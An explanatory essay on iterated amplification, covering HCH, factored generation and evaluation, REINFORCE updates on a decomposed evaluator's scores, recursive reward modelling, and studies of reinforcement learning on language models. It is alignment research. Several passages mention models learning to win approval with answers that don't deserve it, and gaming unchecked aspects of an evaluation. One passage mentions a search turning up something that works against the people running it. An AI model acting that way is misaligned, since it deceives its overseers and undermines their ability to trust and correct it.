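# Letting a model propose and decomposed human reasoning judge: the split between proposer and evaluator in iterated amplification

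## Iterated amplification and the problem of ideas that cannot be broken down

Iterated amplification is a proposed method in AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want. It is meant to train AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later worked on the method at OpenAI, described it in a series of essays from 2016 onwards. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, a model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The combined result becomes training data for the next model. Some good answers seem to come from ideas that nobody can produce by splitting up a question, so one version of the method lets a model propose whole answers and uses the splitting only to judge them.

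Iterated amplification is meant for tasks that lack a ready training signal. In Go, a program can supply the signal by counting the score. For labelling photographs or driving, a person can show the model what to do or grade what it did. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is concerned with tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system, where no single person can do the work or take in enough of it to grade it. Building the transit system to see how it turns out would take ten years for each data point. A system optimized hard for something easier to measure, like user satisfaction, may manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

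Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained the limit of ordinary human feedback in *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode he recorded with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Demonstrations show how to do what the demonstrator can do, but not much about how to do better. Grading can help a model improve further, since people often recognise a performance they could not give, but it stops helping when the grader can no longer tell a better answer from a worse one.

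### One round, with salt and sugar

Christiano's *Capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019; first posted in 2016) gives a very small worked example. Someone asks a weak model whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and the model outputs "I don't know." A person then takes the question, with the same model as an assistant. She asks it how to quantify solubility, and it outputs that you measure how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. She asks how much salt dissolves in a litre (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), then writes down that sugar is about six times more soluble. The model could not produce that answer in one go, and the person did not need to know the figures.

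This step is called amplification, and it makes a person or model more capable by letting it put subquestions to many copies of a model. The person with her assistants is slow, so the second half of the round is distillation, which trains one fast model to reproduce what the slow combination does. In the simplest version, the trainers collect questions with their final answers and train a new model on them. The new model gives the salt-and-sugar answer at once. A person who wants to rank ten kitchen powders by solubility can then ask for each comparison as a single subquestion, and distillation trains the next model to do the ranking directly.

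With H for the human and X for the model, Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the two working together. The whole loop is then

X_(n+1) = Distill(Amplify^H(X_n)).

Shah illustrated iterated amplification with made-up numbers in an earlier podcast episode, the Future of Life Institute's *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*. In his example, a human starts at capability level 5. The distilled copy is only at level 4, because imitation loses some capability, but it is far faster. A human working with many of these copies reaches level 8, and distilling that combination gives level 7. Capability keeps rising as long as amplification adds more than distillation loses.

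Amplification need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues point out that if ten copies of a model working together do ten per cent better than one copy alone, that is already a usable training signal. The scheme does require two things of people, according to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018). They must be able to identify the smaller components of a given piece of the task, and they must be able to do the smallest pieces themselves. Defending a computer network, for example, breaks down into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how those attacks might interact, and eventually into questions as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

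Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles and found evidence that it can train a network. In one puzzle, the model is given a shuffle of 64 items and has to work out where a given item ends up after many repetitions. This is easy to decompose. To find where the item lands after 40 repetitions, the model can ask where it lands after 20, then where that position goes after another 20. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the source of decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But that source was a hand-written program, with no human involved, and the researchers said explicitly that the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

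### The tree behind the training

After many rounds, the latest model imitates a person who had assistants, each of which imitated a person who had assistants, and so on down. Christiano named the idealised version HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", in another 2016 essay, *Humans Consulting HCH* (reposted as paulfchristiano, 2018). If a man called Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as he would with the machine's help, then he is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy. One can picture HCH as a very large tree of people, each answering one question with the help of answers from others like them.

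The definition is circular if Hugh passes each question on unchanged, because the question then goes through an endless series of Hughs and nobody works on it. Vaniver, a commenter on the HCH essay, described a way of using the machine that should terminate. Hugh answers whatever he can, and otherwise splits the question into smaller ones. Given a mathematical conjecture, the first Hugh thinks he could prove it if he had lemmas A, B and C, and asks for each separately. The Hugh who receives A could prove it given three smaller lemmas. Somewhere lower down, a Hugh finds his lemma easy and proves it.

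HCH sets an upper limit on what iterated amplification can teach a model. Christiano noted that, under some simplifying assumptions, repeated amplification converges on something very like HCH. The trained model may well find shortcuts that solve a problem without breaking it down, but it is still trained to match the HCH tree's answers. If the tree cannot do a task, a model that faithfully imitates the tree will not learn to do it either.

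Someone asked Christiano what a ten-level tree of people could do if each person had one day and ten queries, which comes to over a billion person-days. He guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. The questioner was unsure what to make of the guess, since no one in the tree would have enough time to become fluent in calculus.

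Factored cognition is the hypothesis that hard thinking can proceed through many small, mostly independent tasks. The research non-profit Ought took it up as a project. On the project page, *Factored Cognition*, Ought asks readers to imagine what they could find out in 15 minutes at a computer, and then what they could find out if they could hand up to 100 tasks during that time to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of its own. The copies are then given copies to hand tasks to as well.

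Andreas Stuhlmüller described the working set-up in Ought's 2018 talk *Factored Cognition*. Each question gets its own workspace, where one person can write notes, ask subquestions and reply. That person sees only what comes from other workspaces with the question and with the answers to subquestions. The short time limit and the isolation are meant to stop understanding from building up unseen in anybody's head, so that every step is recorded and a model can learn to imitate it. Stuhlmüller also saw a safety benefit, since a bad result could only come about through a chain of steps that people had endorsed. He thought this "far from a guarantee" but a much better place to start.

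The same isolation creates the hard cases. Stuhlmüller's example was a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader would normally meet after solving many easier ones and building up a feel for the subject. Shah's example, in the earlier episode, was the last problem in a differential geometry textbook, given to people who know no differential geometry and have ten minutes each. According to Stuhlmüller, a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm, because its members can carry out the steps of a program by hand, so if it can't solve a problem, that is because it can't come up with the right program by putting short tasks together.

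### Ramanujan's continued fraction

Shah's best-known example of this difficulty, from the episode with Shlegeris, is Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician of the early twentieth century famous for results whose origin he could not explain. In Shah's retelling, people posed very difficult problems to geniuses like Ramanujan and got the answer immediately. Asked how, the genius would say that he had asked himself what the answer should be, and it should be a continued fraction (a number written as a fraction inside a fraction inside a fraction). Then he had asked himself which continued fraction, and got the answer. That account has two steps, but he could not have handed either to somebody else, and Shah said it "does not sound very decomposable".

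This anecdote is told from memory and concerns an extraordinary man, but Rafael Harth argues in the essay *Intuition* that ordinary thinking works the same way. When you catch a ball, your brain does something that approximates Newtonian physics, and you are aware of none of it. On Harth's account, people say "intuition" when they can't explain a result afterwards, but the word doesn't name a special way of thinking, because nearly all the steps of nearly all thinking are hidden. Each person has a stock of operations that feel like single steps, and Ramanujan's included some enormous ones. A tree of people can use the operations its members already have, but new ones mostly come from long experience with many problems, which a person with 15 minutes cannot get. Hiring experts raises the starting point, but on this view the tree can't go far beyond it.

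Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often questioned Christiano's proposals, had raised the problem in general form in 2018, asking him whether iterated amplification could recreate the human capacity for creative insight. People sometimes work on a problem for hours or years until a solution suddenly comes to them. Presumably the brain has been building and testing ways of framing the problem, and using them to guide a search. But people cannot inspect the frameworks or search heuristics their brains have learned, so it is unclear what instructions they could give to anyone else. Dai suggested that Ought add tasks of this kind to its tests. He also worried about whether amplification could compete with systems that learn heuristics through trial and error, which don't need anyone to be able to state those heuristics. Christiano replied that amplification should be able to learn whatever such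 a system can learn.

Shah suggested to Shlegeris that the tree might use brute force and try an exponential number of possibilities, since it is allowed to be extremely large. Or it might discover intuitions that work in practice and then rely on them. Shlegeris objected that nobody can answer a mathematics problem by searching exponentially many branches. He argued that training can compress a huge human process into a fast model only if the process was huge because it was inefficient and the underlying problem was manageable. Shah partly agreed, saying that if a person can solve the problem in a flash, then some efficient method exists, but he left open whether distillation would find it. Shlegeris put the chance of factored cognition "basically working out" at 30 to 50 per cent, and Shah said that after a day's thought his own estimate could be anywhere between 20 and 80 per cent.

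### Decomposing only the judgement

In the salt-and-sugar example, the pieces *produce* the answer. This is factored generation. It is easily confused with factored evaluation, which breaks up the work of judging an answer that already exists. The main real-world example that Christiano and colleagues gave is factored evaluation. They start with two designs for a transit system and ask which is better. Their subquestions cover how useful each design is, what it would cost to build and maintain, which groups of riders it serves badly, and what might go wrong. None of these subquestions would lead anyone to invent a transit system. Ought (2020) later tested factored evaluation with human participants, using short arguments about movie reviews.

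One possible way to handle cases like Ramanujan's is to have a trained model produce the idea, by whatever opaque process it uses, and decompose only the judging. The model is then the proposer, and whatever scores its candidates is the evaluator. A decomposed evaluator reaches its verdict through small questions, each answered with little context. If the proposer outputs a continued fraction, nobody has to know where it came from, because the evaluator can compute its first few values and test them against the problem.

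Christiano had a version of this from the start, called max-HCH, which he defined alongside plain HCH. In max-HCH, a learning algorithm outputs whatever maximises the evaluation of a human who can consult max-HCH in turn. He didn't know whether either system would be as capable as the learning algorithm inside it, but his intuition was that max-HCH probably could be and that the version built on predicting the human probably couldn't. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, by William Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019), describes how the two parts interact. The model samples an answer X to a question Y, the amplified system is asked "How good is answer X to Y?", and its evaluation is used to train the model.

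The tree no longer has to find the idea, but the design now depends on two claims. The first is that oversight needs only evaluation, so people who can judge a system's answers but not produce them have all the control they need. The second is that people can judge a new informal argument, one in ordinary or mathematical prose that leaves steps to the reader, without reconstructing the insight behind it. Christiano gave a reason to doubt that judging arguments is much easier than producing them. He wrote in *Capability amplification* that evaluating arguments may look easier than solving problems from scratch, but that a group with a way to evaluate arguments will find it so much easier to create them together that the gap is "probably only superficial". If he is right, a tree of people who could never have had Ramanujan's idea may also struggle to tell whether it is a good one.

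## Training a proposer on the verdicts of a decomposed evaluator

A proposer that outputs continued fractions is only useful if training makes it output good ones, and the training signal has to come from the evaluator. William_S described a procedure for this in his 2019 post. He usually thought of amplification as a kind of imitation, and he was puzzled by Christiano's mentions of a version that used reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model tries outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so nobody has to supply a correct output. Christiano replied in the comments that he usually meant reinforcement learning for the distillation step.

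Call the current model M1. M2 is its amplified version, a number of copies of M1 working together on pieces of a question. Y is the question and D is the set of permitted answers, which might be the moves in an Atari game, every text under 100 characters, or every probability between 0 and 1. One update has three steps:

1. M1 samples an answer X to Y.
2. The training program asks M2 "How good is answer X to Y?", and M2 works through subquestions and returns a score.
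3. The program changes M1's parameters in the direction M2("How good is answer X to Y?") · ∇ log p_M(X).

Here p_M(X) is the probability that M1 gives to X, and ∇ log p_M(X) is the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The score sets the size of the step. The formula doesn't need a derivative of M2, which can't be differentiated because it is a long exchange of questions and answers, possibly involving people. Shah identified the rule as REINFORCE, the standard method for rewards that can't be differentiated.

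Shah was less sure why anyone would need reinforcement learning here. It usually deals with long sequences of actions, where the hard part is working out which action earned the reward, whereas M1 gives one answer and gets one score. Christiano pointed out that the model still outputs its answer one word at a time. Shah then restated the problem: the state is the question plus the answer so far, each action appends a word, and every action earns zero reward except the last, which earns M2's score. A proposer that writes a 500-word argument therefore gets a single score for all 500 words, and training needs many samples to work out which words helped.

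### Search, then imitate

The same post by William_S gives a second update, which he called the imitation version. The program starts with M1's own answer as the best so far, X\*. It then repeatedly draws another answer from D, has M2 score both, and keeps the new one if it scores higher. After a set number of draws, it adjusts M1 to make X\* more probable. This looks a lot like expert iteration, the method behind AlphaGo Zero, in which a slow search finds good moves and a network learns to play them directly. OpenAI also compared iterated amplification in general to expert iteration, but noted that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, such as who wins a game of Go, while amplification has to create its own.

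William_S claimed that, given perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both updates converge on argmax_X M2(X), the answer that M2 scores highest. He concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't change which tasks the system can do, or radically change how it does them.

Wei Dai didn't see why an imitation learner would look for the highest-scoring answer. It should give whatever answer M2 gives when asked Y directly. If M2 searches only a small part of D, perhaps for safety, an imitator should reproduce the result of that limited search. Shah agreed that both schemes sounded like reinforcement learning. If you replace M2's score with any other reward, the "imitation" version becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that combines random search with gradient steps. He suggested that to imitate M2, you would run it on many questions and train M1 on the question-answer pairs.

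William_S answered that he meant imitating a person who may do anything, including searching every possible output for the one that scores best. Telling people to search only a little might make the system less capable, and nobody had worked out what a safe limited search would look like. That is a fair warning about imitation, but Dai and Shah were right about the algorithm. Shah's version requires the tree to come up with the answer, while both of William_S's updates train a proposer, since the answer can come from anywhere and the tree only scores it.

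His claim about the optimum also holds only in the limit. In real training runs, he expected the search-and-imitate update to converge faster when human data gives the model a good start, because it avoids the need to explore. He expected REINFORCE to do better when the start is poor, or when the model can't exactly reproduce what people demonstrated.

### One update with numbers

Suppose Y is one of Ramanujan's problems and M1 has only three candidate answers. A is the routine approach, B is the routine approach with a small repair, and C is the continued fraction. M1 nearly always outputs A. M2 can correctly rate C far above the other two.

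| Answer | Probability | M2's score | Score minus mean | Expected logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, routine | 0.90 | 0.2 | -0.016 | -0.0144 |
| B, repaired | 0.09 | 0.3 | +0.084 | +0.0076 |
| C, continued fraction | 0.01 | 0.9 | +0.684 | +0.0068 |

The mean score is 0.90 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.216. A logit is the raw number behind each probability, and raising one answer's logit makes that answer more likely relative to the others. If the program adjusts the three logits directly, the REINFORCE rule changes each of them, on average, in proportion to

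p_i × (score_i − mean score).

C exceeds the mean by eight times as much as B does, but its probability rises slightly less because M1 samples it a ninth as often. With a step size of one, the update raises C's probability from 1 per cent to about 1.02 per cent.

A better evaluator would hardly speed this up. Even if M2 judged perfectly, scoring C at 1 and the other two at 0, C's logit would rise by only 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If M1 gave C a probability of one in a million, the expected change would be around 0.0000007, and a run of 100,000 samples would have about a 90% chance of never including C. M2 can reward an insight only after M1 proposes it, so its scores don't make M1 likely to propose it the first time.

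Those figures are averages, and single updates vary widely around them. Nine times in ten the program draws A, and since A's score is positive, that update raises A's logit by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. One time in a hundred it draws C and raises C's logit by 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. Over many updates, the rare large steps outweigh the frequent small ones. In his reply to Shah, Christiano mentioned a value function baseline, the usual way to reduce this noise. The program predicts the mean score and subtracts it from the actual score before multiplying, so a draw of A now lowers A's logit by 0.0016. The expected update stays the same.

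The search-and-imitate update seems to avoid the problem. If the program draws evenly from the three answers, five draws will find C 87 per cent of the time, however low a probability M1 gives it. How far the update then moves C's logit depends on which gradient it uses. William_S wrote the gradient of the probability, which moves the logit by 0.0099. Ordinary supervised training uses the gradient of the logarithm, which moves it by 0.99, a hundred times as far. But drawing evenly from D is only practical when D is tiny. There are about 10^143 texts of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space, and almost all of them are gibberish. For written answers, the program has to draw its candidates from a model, so the chance of finding C depends on that model again.

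### How better proposals improve the judging

M2 consists of copies of M1, so training M1 should also improve the judging. William_S at first couldn't see how. In his Atari example, amplification builds a system that judges how good an action is in a given game state, and a learner is then trained to output the best action. Improvement seemed to stop there, because knowing the best action doesn't obviously help with judging actions.

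His answer was that judging also involves searching. To judge action A in state S, the amplified system asks which information about the action's consequences would help most. That question has a huge number of possible answers, some far more useful than others, so a proposer can learn to answer it by maximising the score on another question, "How useful is information I about the consequences of action A in state S?" Once M1 gets better at finding useful information, M2 gets better at judging actions. William_S suggested training explanations the same way, with M1 explaining its judgement of an action and M2 scoring the explanation.

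The same goes for asking which riders a transit system serves badly, as in the example from Christiano and colleagues. Somebody has to think of night-shift workers before anyone can check how well a design serves them, so a model trained to propose neglected groups would make the comparison of designs more reliable.

The improvement only affects the parts of the judging that are searches. If M2 gives a bad verdict because the person at the top weighs the subanswers badly, better subanswers may not help. The scores also change during training. Suppose M2, now with better subanswers, finds a flaw in the repair and cuts B's score from 0.3 to 0.1. With the probabilities unchanged, the mean falls to 0.198. B's logit now goes down, and A starts to gain slightly because its unchanged score is now just above the mean. C's expected gain rises from 0.0068 to 0.0070.

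William_S thought one could treat every question in such a system as a request for the answer the overseer approves of most. The system could then learn to split up problems better than the people who first demonstrated how. He also worried that a long series of updates might move its behaviour far from theirs, and suggested limiting this drift.

### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

In the comments on William_S's post, Shah suggested that the evaluator could compare two answers and say which is better, instead of scoring each one separately. People often find this easier because they don't have to decide whether an argument deserves 0.6 or 0.7, or keep the scale consistent across questions.

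But a comparison discards the size of the difference. If M2 always picks the higher-scoring of two answers, and picks at random when both are the same, an answer's reward is its chance of beating a fresh sample from M1. For the same three answers, that is 0.45 for A, 0.945 for B and 0.995 for C. The mean is 0.5, and the expected logit changes are proportional to -0.045, +0.040 and +0.005. B and C gained almost equally under scoring, but B now gains eight times as much as C, because nearly every comparison is against A, which B beats just as surely as C does. C still wins eventually, since it beats both other answers, but the model first spends a long time learning to output the repaired routine.

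### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, describes another version of the design. A user gives feedback on what an agent does, a second network called the reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions. The user therefore doesn't have to judge every attempt, which matters when an agent may need weeks' worth of play to learn one Atari game.

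"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" proposes making reward modeling recursive for tasks the user can't judge alone. The user trains a first agent, A_1, with ordinary feedback. A_1 then helps the user judge the work of A_2, A_2 helps with A_3, and so on. The paper's example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading and grading a whole novel for each piece of feedback would be very slow, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, follow how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Most educated people could do any of those jobs, even if they couldn't write the novel.

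Leike and colleagues describe the scheme as iterated amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. They compare plain reward modelling to solving ∃x φ(x), where the agent finds a behaviour x and the user checks whether it has the property φ. With one assistant, it resembles ∃x ∀y φ(x, y), where one agent proposes x, another responds with y, and the user judges x in light of y. If x is a plan and y an objection, the plan has to survive every objection. Each further assistant adds another alternation of quantifiers.

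The decomposition has to be exhaustive. If nobody checks some aspect of the novel, such as whether it copies whole chapters from another book, training may change that aspect in any way that raises the rest of the score. In factored generation, by contrast, a forgotten subquestion usually just leaves a gap in the answer. Leike and colleagues hoped that one agent could propose how to split up the evaluation while another pointed out what the first had missed. They left open whether the mistakes of early agents would grow as later agents were trained with their help.

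Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RLAC* that when language models are trained on open-ended writing tasks, a response has to satisfy so many criteria, many of them implicit, that checking them all takes too many resources and assessments end up incomplete. They train with an adversarial critic instead of checking every criterion.

### Approval-based amplification

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares versions of amplification by what each would converge on after perfect training. Imitative amplification would converge on HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. Approval-based amplification, which trains the model to maximise the approval of its amplified version, would converge on a tree in which people alternate with models. Each model maximises the approval of a human who consults the previous model.

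This counts against William_S's claim that the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning makes little difference to what the system can do. Hubinger noted that the imitative version won't compete if important tasks need flashes of insight that trees of people can't replicate, whereas a model trained on approval might come up with ideas and arguments that no human would have. But it is much harder to give assurances about a finished tree of approval-trained models, because they could have learned any behaviour that earns approval, including giving answers that don't deserve it.

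One way to get HCH back is for the human to decide on her own answer before seeing the model's, and then base her approval of the model's answer on how close it is to hers. But that defeats the purpose of having a proposer, because a human who would have written down the routine approach would give Ramanujan's continued fraction a very low score.

Recursive reward modelling differs from approval-based training in its time horizon. Approval is given one step at a time, which Hubinger saw as a safety advantage because it suits a model that doesn't plan around later consequences. A reward model can be trained to give high reward for results that arrive after many steps. This may teach long-term strategies that step-by-step approval wouldn't encourage, and Hubinger thought those strategies could be dangerous as well as useful.

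### How much a score can teach

Hubinger also suggested that approval might give a richer training signal than imitation, since evaluating behaviour is generally easier than producing it. He added that this wasn't certain, because a powerful language model could also give a fairly informative measure of the distance from a demonstration. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, objected that a score is a single number, or just a yes or no, while a demonstration contains the whole behaviour. He thought evaluation's real advantage was that it works on more problems. Hubinger replied that evaluation can be richer in many cases, citing reinforcement learning compared with simply copying an expert.

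The three-answer example supports Shimi on the amount of information. Showing answer C to M1, which gives it a probability of 0.01, conveys log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, while a verdict on which of two answers is better conveys at most one bit. One supervised step on C raises its logit by 0.99, roughly 145 times the expected gain from one scored sample. So anyone who already has the continued fraction should show it to the model. But this design is meant for cases where nobody has such an answer, and people can give only a small amount of information about an answer that M1 has produced.

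### Ought's change of direction

Ought faced this choice in its experiments with people. Ought (2018) described seven one-hour online sessions of factored generation, each with seven to ten participants. Participants mostly worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and usually had 90 seconds per workspace. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. To save time, Ought added "oracles", participants who had all the background information and no time limit. They answered the subquestions that were least useful for testing whether decomposition works.

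In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) illustrates the change with an exercise about finding nouns. In the earlier experiments, a participant would answer the question "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?" with a list. In the new ones, the participant chooses the better of two candidate answers.

Ought gave four reasons for favoring factored evaluation. First, experts, including machine learning systems trained end to end, can already produce good answers to some questions, and reproducing that ability piece by piece is pointless if people can evaluate the results. Second, checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Third, interesting tasks needed enormous decomposition trees. Fourth, Ought could shrink these trees by letting oracles stand in for whole branches and an adversary choose which branches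 to expand, but that made the experiment close to factored evaluation already.

The fourth reason is that training with factored evaluation doesn't require measuring how close an answer is to a demonstration, because the verdicts already rank the answers. A model that learns from demonstrations but can't copy them exactly needs such a measure to tell which of its imperfect copies is least bad. Counting matching words would be a poor measure, because a proof with a single wrong sign may be worthless even though it matches the original almost perfectly, while a correct proof by another route hardly matches at all.

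This last reason and the first are the strongest for training a proposer. Tree size is a weaker argument, since Ought's evaluation trees soon grew very large as well. A system built this way also has to be good at judging answers as well as producing them. If judging an answer takes quite different subquestions from producing one, this adds work that factored generation avoids. Ought expected that deployed systems would probably use both approaches, or another mechanism that combined their advantages.

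The change also altered Ought's terminology. According to Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, Ought first used "factored cognition" to mean splitting up a question in order to answer it. It renamed that "factored generation" and kept "factored cognition" for any use of decomposition to help with hard questions.

Stuhlmüller matched Ought's two kinds of experiment to the two ways of doing distillation. Decomposing the task corresponds to amplification with imitation learning, where the model copies the tree's answers, and decomposing the evaluation corresponds to amplification with reinforcement learning, where the tree's verdicts serve as rewards. Looking back at his 2018 talk, he wrote that he would now describe distillation as reinforcement learning. Imitation is easier to explain, but "ultimately you probably need RL to be competitive". The match covers only half of the procedure,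 because the experts in Ought's experiments were people who already knew how to argue, and no update rule changed their answers in response to the judges' verdicts.

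## What the proposer supplies

A proposer can supply two separate things: an idea, such as Ramanujan's continued fraction, and an argument that the evaluator can check. Harth gives a similar example in *Intuition*, in which you see a mathematical conjecture, immediately feel that it is true, and find a short proof two minutes after being asked why. Harth points out that the proof can't be the reason you believed the conjecture, since you believed it first.

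Sometimes the proposer only needs to supply the idea, as with a completed Sudoku, which the evaluator can check directly. But a transit plan, or a formula meant to hold for every whole number, is hard to judge without a supporting argument, and a model that is good at finding ideas may not be good at defending them.

### Three sources of ideas

The easiest source of proposals is a pretrained model, sampled many times without further training. Researchers measure its success with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on olympiad-level mathematics problems. It solved 10.2 per cent in one attempt and 69.1 per cent within 256. The researchers identified the correct answers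 with an answer key. For a question nobody has answered, there is no key, so the evaluator has to judge all 256 candidates. If it wrongly accepts one bad candidate in a hundred, it will accept two or three wrong answers on average.

A second source is imitation of experts. Over her career, Harth's chess professional has learned to judge directly how promising certain positions are. She can't write down how she does it, but trainers can collect positions and her verdicts, and a network may learn to predict the verdicts from the positions. Nobody has to state the steps, so the objection from intuition doesn't apply. Yue and colleagues studied a similar case, a small model trained on long written solutions from a much stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its pass@k curve was well above that of the model it started from, which they took as a sign that it had learned new patterns of reasoning. But imitation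 requires expert examples, so it could give a proposer some of Ramanujan's habits only if he had left enough worked answers to learn from.

The third source is reinforcement by the evaluator, using the update rule described earlier. In principle, this could give the model ideas that no expert had and that were not in its training text. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in practice, and they did so well before anyone could test it on language models.

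### The 2018 exchange about search

When Wei Dai asked about creative insight in 2018, part of Christiano's answer was that the amplified system could do the exponential search itself, which would give amplification the same structure as reinforcement learning. He thought the hard part was doing this without the search turning up something that works against the people running it. Dai didn't follow, because an amplified system that really searches exponentially many candidates would be exponentially slow, and an ordinary reinforcement learner presumably wouldn't be.

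Christiano replied that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, faces the same problem. It can't explore the whole tree of moves, so it searches a small part and trains a network to imitate the result. In the next round it applies the network to the positions where its search stops, so the same amount of searching reaches deeper into the tree, though the program never runs the full search.

William_S explained this using a search over strings of zeros and ones. There are 1,024 strings of length 10, few enough for the amplified system to try them all. Distillation then produces a model that learns which branches it can skip. The amplified version of that model should then handle strings of length 11 without trying all 2,048.

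Dai answered with a counterexample. Each question comes with a string t, and the task is to find a string s that passes a fixed test involving t. Suppose the distilled model has learned that the first bit of s nearly always matches the parity of t (whether t contains an even or odd number of ones). At length 10, this halves the search to 512 strings. A copy of the model then has to find a string of length 11, and it splits the question in the obvious way, asking one copy for a solution that starts with 0 and another for a solution that starts with 1. Each subquestion fixes the first bit and leaves ten free, so the parity rule doesn't narrow either search. Together they cover all 2,048 strings, 1,024 each. The network contains the rule, but the copy that splits the question can't look inside the network to use it.

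William_S suggested first asking, before each search, how likely the partial solution is to lead to a complete one. The distilled model can learn to answer that quickly. In Dai's example, its answer would reflect the parity rule even though no copy can state it, and the top copy would search the more likely half first. The search would then usually cover at most 1,024 strings, though the worst case would still be 2,048. Go programs do much the same when they use a value network to choose which position to examine next.

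Dai objected that this works only because the rule happens to concern which branch to take. If the model has instead learned to run some algorithm on t that outputs a list of guesses, and then to check them in order, a question about partial strings wouldn't capture much of what it does.

William_S answered first that the shortcuts don't all have to carry over to larger problems, as long as enough of them do to keep the search getting deeper each round. AlphaGo's first network, for example, had learned only enough of the heuristics of the experts it imitated to guide a search. Second, he suggested that a model that can run the guessing algorithm at length 10 might also be able to run it at length 11, although he thought the simple deep reinforcement learning methods of the time were bad at this. He wasn't sure that these points solved the problem, and he conceded that for some range of abilities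 an unaligned system might solve a problem that an aligned one couldn't.

I think the exchange does answer Dai's first worry.

  

Amplification never has to run the full exponential search if shortcuts learned on small problems speed up larger ones. The exchange doesn't settle whether they do for problems that anyone cares about. A proposer also somewhat weakens the counterexample, because nobody has to split the length-11 question. The trainers can ask the model for the whole string, and it can use its parity rule without anyone knowing that it has one. But if the old shortcuts don't help with a larger problem, training has to find new ones.

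### New solutions, or the same ones more often

Yue and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer against a known solution or runs the code against tests. Such a program is close to a perfect evaluator, so the results mostly reflect what the proposer can learn. They compared base models with the same models after this training in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, drawing k samples per problem, with k up to 1,024. The trained models did better at small k, but as k grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. The table gives the percentages for one training run.

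| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. But on an easier benchmark, each of the six training algorithms produced a model that scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts, and in a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved one that the base model never did.

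Their explanation counts against the AlphaZero analogy. AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and kept improving. A language model chooses among vastly more possible outputs, so it can earn rewards only by starting from what it learned in pretraining. Nearly any output far from that is nonsense and earns no reward, so training keeps the model close to its pretrained behavior.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, replied that pass@k counts lucky answers, because a base model given a thousand attempts can reach the right number through bad reasoning. They counted an answer only if another AI model also judged the reasoning correct, and on that measure a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its base at every k up to 1,024. Luck probably inflates the base models' mathematics scores, but it can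 hardly explain their coding results, since a program is unlikely to pass every test by accident. Yue and colleagues had also read the solutions to some of the hardest problems themselves, and found valid reasoning from the base model for 24 of 25 problems in one set and 5 of 6 in another.

The clearest counterexample comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They wrote puzzles that ask the model to build a factory, in an invented programming language, that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, a four-billion-parameter model solved nothing in 128 attempts per puzzle. Rewarding only complete solutions failed because every attempt scored zero. So they first rewarded the fraction of tests a program passed, then switched to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 more steps, the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles.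 Then its success rate rose sharply, and it ended at 100 per cent.

The model may have had a small chance of solving the test puzzles even if it failed all 128 attempts at each. If all 12,800 attempts on the 100 puzzles failed, the true success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000, but it could still have been above zero. In practice, partial credit took the model from never solving these puzzles to always solving them. A decomposed evaluator could also give partial credit, since it judges the pieces of an answer separately. This helps when half-right answers lead toward right ones. It may not help with one of Ramanujan's problems, where the routine approach may have no piece in common with the continued fraction.

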